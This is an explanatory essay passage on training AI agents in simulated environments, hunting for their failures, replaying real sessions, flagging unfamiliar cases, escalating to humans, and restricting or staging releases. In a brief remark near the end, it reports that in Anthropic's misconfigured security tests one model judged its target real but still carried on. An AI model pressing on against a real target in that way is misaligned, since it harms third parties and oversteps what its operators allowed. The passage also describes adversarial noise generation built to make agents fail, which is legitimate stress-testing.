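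Simia can also respond to an agent's actions during reinforcement learning. On office tasks involving two applications, an agent trained this way succeeded 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.8 percent for one trained in the benchmark's own software. With three applications, the figures were 34.5 and 28.6 percent. The agent trained with Simia probably did better because the simulated environment gave better explanations. In one example, the original software returned only a fixed failure message, while the language model reported that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Real software often returns unhelpful messages too, but the agent kept its advantage when tested in the original software.

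All of Simia's final tests were synthetic. The example episodes also came from the same distribution as τ-bench's tasks, so the τ²-bench result is weak evidence of how agents would handle unfamiliar situations. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator may differ from real deployments in ways that bias the training.

### From imagined to "real" environments

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe DreamGym, in which an agent practises in an environment simulated by a language model, then does a small amount of practice in the original environment. They first train the language model on recorded episodes to predict how the environment will respond to each action. To keep its predictions consistent, they give it the episode so far and similar steps from past episodes.

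The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B trained with one of the two learning algorithms tested. A step is one action and its result, and an episode often has about ten steps.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the original environment | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Imagined steps only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Imagined steps, then 5,000 original steps | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

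Across three models and both algorithms, the combined method beat training in the original environment in 15 of 18 comparisons. Imagined practice alone did slightly worse in most of the WebShop and ALFWorld comparisons, but it used far fewer resources. It still depended on original data, because the predicting model had learned from recorded episodes.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues call the combined method "sim-to-real", but all three original environments are benchmarks. WebShop is an artificial shop, ALFWorld is a simulated household, and WebArena-Lite uses copies of websites. DreamGym shows that skills can transfer from a cheap simulation to a more exact one, but these experiments did not test whether the skills then transfer to live websites.

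DreamGym includes a limited test on unfamiliar tasks. Agents that practised on imagined shop tasks did better on WebArena than agents that had learned from WebArena examples, and the same held in the other direction. Performance fell sharply when agents moved from websites to the simulated household. Practice therefore seems to help with new tasks when the tools and the structure of the work are similar.

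### Environments based on real tools

In *Agent-World* (a different system from Agent World Model), Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) take their material from real services. They collect descriptions of tools that people have published for agents, along with product documents from various industries. One agent searches the web for data on each topic and builds a database, and another writes tools that read and change it. The result is 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

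The tools have realistic purposes, but their behaviour is still a reconstruction. A tool stays in the collection if it passes more than half of its tests, even if it fails the rest. A generated task stays only if an agent solves it in at least two of five attempts. A task that the agent can solve one time in 20 has only about a 2 percent chance of passing this filter. The filter therefore removes many rare and difficult tasks along with the impossible ones.

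Training on more generated environments raised the average score on four groups of tests from 18.4 percent with none to 38.5 percent with nearly 2,000, though the gains slowed after 500. On τ²-bench's shop tasks, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 72.8 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for the Qwen3 model it started from. Some of this improvement probably came from imitating a stronger model, because the agent first learned from 40,000 of that model's episodes.

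Agent-World's final evaluation used 23 benchmarks. Some contain real material, such as software bugs from public projects, but none tested the agent with its own users in a working service. The agent scored 30.5 percent on Claw-Eval, a test of AI assistants for which it had no special training, compared with 25.6 percent for the original Qwen3 model. This is modest evidence that varied environments help with new tasks, but it doesn't show whether they help with new kinds of fault.

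### Searching for situations in which the agent fails

Random variation wastes effort on situations that an agent already handles well. Developers can instead search for its failures and train on those.

Agent-World trains an agent on its weak spots in rounds. In each round, the agent attempts new tasks in a selection of environments, and a second agent reads the failed episodes to identify what went wrong. The system then generates more tasks of the kind that caused trouble and trains the agent on them. After two rounds, a 14-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 52.4 to 55.8 percent on BFCL V4, a test of tool use, and from 29.5 to 38.1 percent on the database tasks in MCP-Mark. The steps between published scores suggest that there are only 21 of these database tasks, so the second gain amounts to fewer than two extra tasks per run. Both gains are measured against the agent before the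 extra training, so it's unclear how much came from targeting weak spots and how much from more practice.

DreamGym gives priority to tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. It measures a task's value by the variance of its rewards, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate p. This is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It falls to about 0.05 for an edge case that the agent gets right one time in 20, and to zero for one it never gets right. The method makes learning efficient, but it tends to neglect the edge cases the agent fails most often until the agent has learned enough from easier tasks to sometimes succeed at them.

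AgentNoiseBench searches more directly for noise that makes agents fail. It repeatedly rewrites the instructions to its noise generator to lower the performance of a strong agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while leaving each task solvable. Every agent is then tested with the same generator. Developers could train agents on this kind of noise, provided they kept a separate generator for the final test. Otherwise, an agent might do well only because it had learned one generator's patterns.

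All three searches are limited to situations their generators can produce. They are good at finding weaknesses that developers would recognise but had not located. A failure that depends on a tired remote assistant or a customer's angry brother will not appear in an environment without such people.

### Replaying real sessions

Records of real use can supply situations that neither developers nor language models included. The simplest method is to give the agent the first part of a recorded session and ask for its next action. A person who knows how the session ended can judge that action, and training can use the judgment as a reward.

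Replaying a recorded episode works for only one decision at a time. Suppose an employee asked a customer for a photograph of the doorstep, and the customer sent it. If the agent asks for a neighbour's name instead, the record contains no reply. The developer can restore the database to its earlier state and let the tools respond normally, but a simulated customer has to take over the conversation. The replay is therefore most accurate at the start and becomes more artificial each time the agent makes a choice that differs from the record.

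Records can also guide what a simulator produces. Wang, Chen and colleagues chose the kinds of noise in AgentNoiseBench by looking for common and damaging problems in logs of people using agents. The 2020 driving paper describes a robotics method that repeatedly adjusts the range of random variation until an agent behaves similarly in simulation and reality. DreamGym's stored experiences also guide its simulator, but they start with benchmark recordings instead of records from deployment.

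Replaying recorded sessions requires developers to protect customers' privacy and work out the right response to each session. Rare situations remain rare in the records, so a developer may have only one example of each. Training on that example can teach the agent its details instead of the general lesson. An update meant to correct a known fault can also fail, as Waymo's school bus update appears to have done. To check for these problems, developers can train the agent on several variations of a recorded failure and test it on other real incidents kept out of training.

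### Can the real environment wait until the end?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that agents need varied, informative practice in which actions have sensible consequences, but that the environment doesn't have to be perfectly realistic. They say a small amount of practice in the original environment can come later. DreamGym's results support this for average performance.

Dong and colleagues are more doubtful about imagined environments, because language models make things up and often depart from how real systems behave. They report that an agent trained with a simulator scored 23.9 percent on BFCL V4, compared with 40.4 percent for Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size. But the same agent scored higher than Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench, with 31.8 percent against 26.2 percent. This suggests that simulated practice can help with some kinds of work but not others.

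A stronger objection is that more simulation will not remove the errors that remain after general training if they come from things nobody knows how to simulate, such as how a frightened customer reacts. More simulation may even hide these errors, because the agent's score in simulation will keep rising.

A short final stage in the real environment does not answer this objection. DreamGym's 5,000 original steps amount to about 500 episodes, so a situation that occurs once in 10,000 episodes has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in them. The stage can correct frequent differences, such as the format of error messages, but it will still miss most rare situations. Developers would have to create those deliberately in the real setting, for example by having staff pose as customers or by cutting off a payment service during a supervised trial.

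Both sides can be right, because general skill and rare errors need different measurements. The disagreement matters most when a developer has to divide a budget between simulation and real practice. A direct comparison would train two agents on the same total budget, with more simulation for one and more real practice for the other, and test both on real incidents that neither had seen. The Simia, DreamGym and Agent-World results don't include such a comparison.

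### Recognising the unfamiliar

Even a well-trained agent will meet situations it has not practised. Developers can reduce the harm by detecting these situations while the agent is working. One method compares each session with the training sessions and flags those unlike any of them. Another has the agent propose its next action several times and flags the session if the proposals disagree. The second method multiplies the computation required, and it misses mistakes the agent makes consistently.

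False alarms are another problem. Suppose 1.2 percent of a shop's sessions are of a new kind, and a detector flags 90 percent of those along with 5 percent of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 sessions, it will flag 108 new ones and 494 familiar ones. Fewer than one in five of the flagged sessions are new, and the detector misses 12 new ones.

Recognising an edge case also helps only if the agent then acts correctly. In Anthropic's misconfigured security tests, one model concluded that its target was real but still carried on. Some faults leave no visible sign. For example, a sales table with half its rows missing can look complete.

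### Asking for help

An agent that has recognised an unfamiliar situation can pass it to a person. In principle, it should do so when the chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of that mistake exceeds the cost of the person's help. If help costs £2 and a mistake costs £40, the agent should ask for help whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 5 percent. But its estimate of that chance is likely to be least reliable in situations it has never practised.

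Reviewing flagged sessions can require many staff. If the shop has 100,000 sessions a day, the detector above will flag about 6,000 of them. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 300 hours a day, or 38 people working eight-hour shifts.

People also make mistakes, as Waymo's remote assistant did about the school bus in Austin. And there may not be enough people to help when many agents need it at once, as when requests overwhelmed Waymo's operators during the San Francisco power cut. A company therefore needs a safe default for agents that get no reply. A shop agent can usually leave an order unchanged and promise a response tomorrow, but a car that waits in a junction may block an ambulance.

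### Restricting what the agent does

Restricting an agent's operating conditions prevents failures even when developers don't understand their cause. Waymo's cars can't enter closed freeway lanes while the company keeps them off freeways. That restriction is stronger protection than a software update that may not have fixed the problem.

A restricted agent does less work. If cars are kept off freeways, passengers may have longer journeys, and the cars spend more time on other roads, which have their own dangers. A restriction also has to be easy to enforce. A car with a map can easily avoid freeways, but avoiding flooded roads requires someone to predict or detect the flood.

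A company could require human approval for a shop agent's refunds over £200. The limit holds whatever causes a mistaken refund, including causes nobody has imagined. It doesn't protect the company from an agent that wrongly pays a thousand refunds of £199, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

### Releasing an agent in stages

A company can give a new version of an agent to a small share of its users first. Suppose a fault affects one session in 1,000 and the company has 100,000 sessions a day. A full release would cause about 100 failures a day, while using the new version in only 1 percent of sessions would cause about one.

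Staged release works less well for rarer faults. If a fault affects one session in 100,000, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would wait 100 days on average to see it. A full release would reveal the fault sooner, after the same number of affected sessions on average. Staging helps because fewer sessions fail between the first failure and the fix.

That delay can be long. Waymo took about eight weeks from the first known school bus violation to finish updating its fleet, and had received 12 citations by then. If only a tenth of the fleet had received the faulty software, the company might have expected one or two citations. Comparing those cars with the rest would also have made the cause easier to find.

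Releasing the new version in stages delays improvements for most users and requires the company to run two versions at once. If the new version is safer overall, the delay also causes harm. Staging can't reveal group effects, such as a queue for remote assistance, until the group is large enough to produce them, so the company has to model those effects separately or keep enough operators in reserve at each stage.
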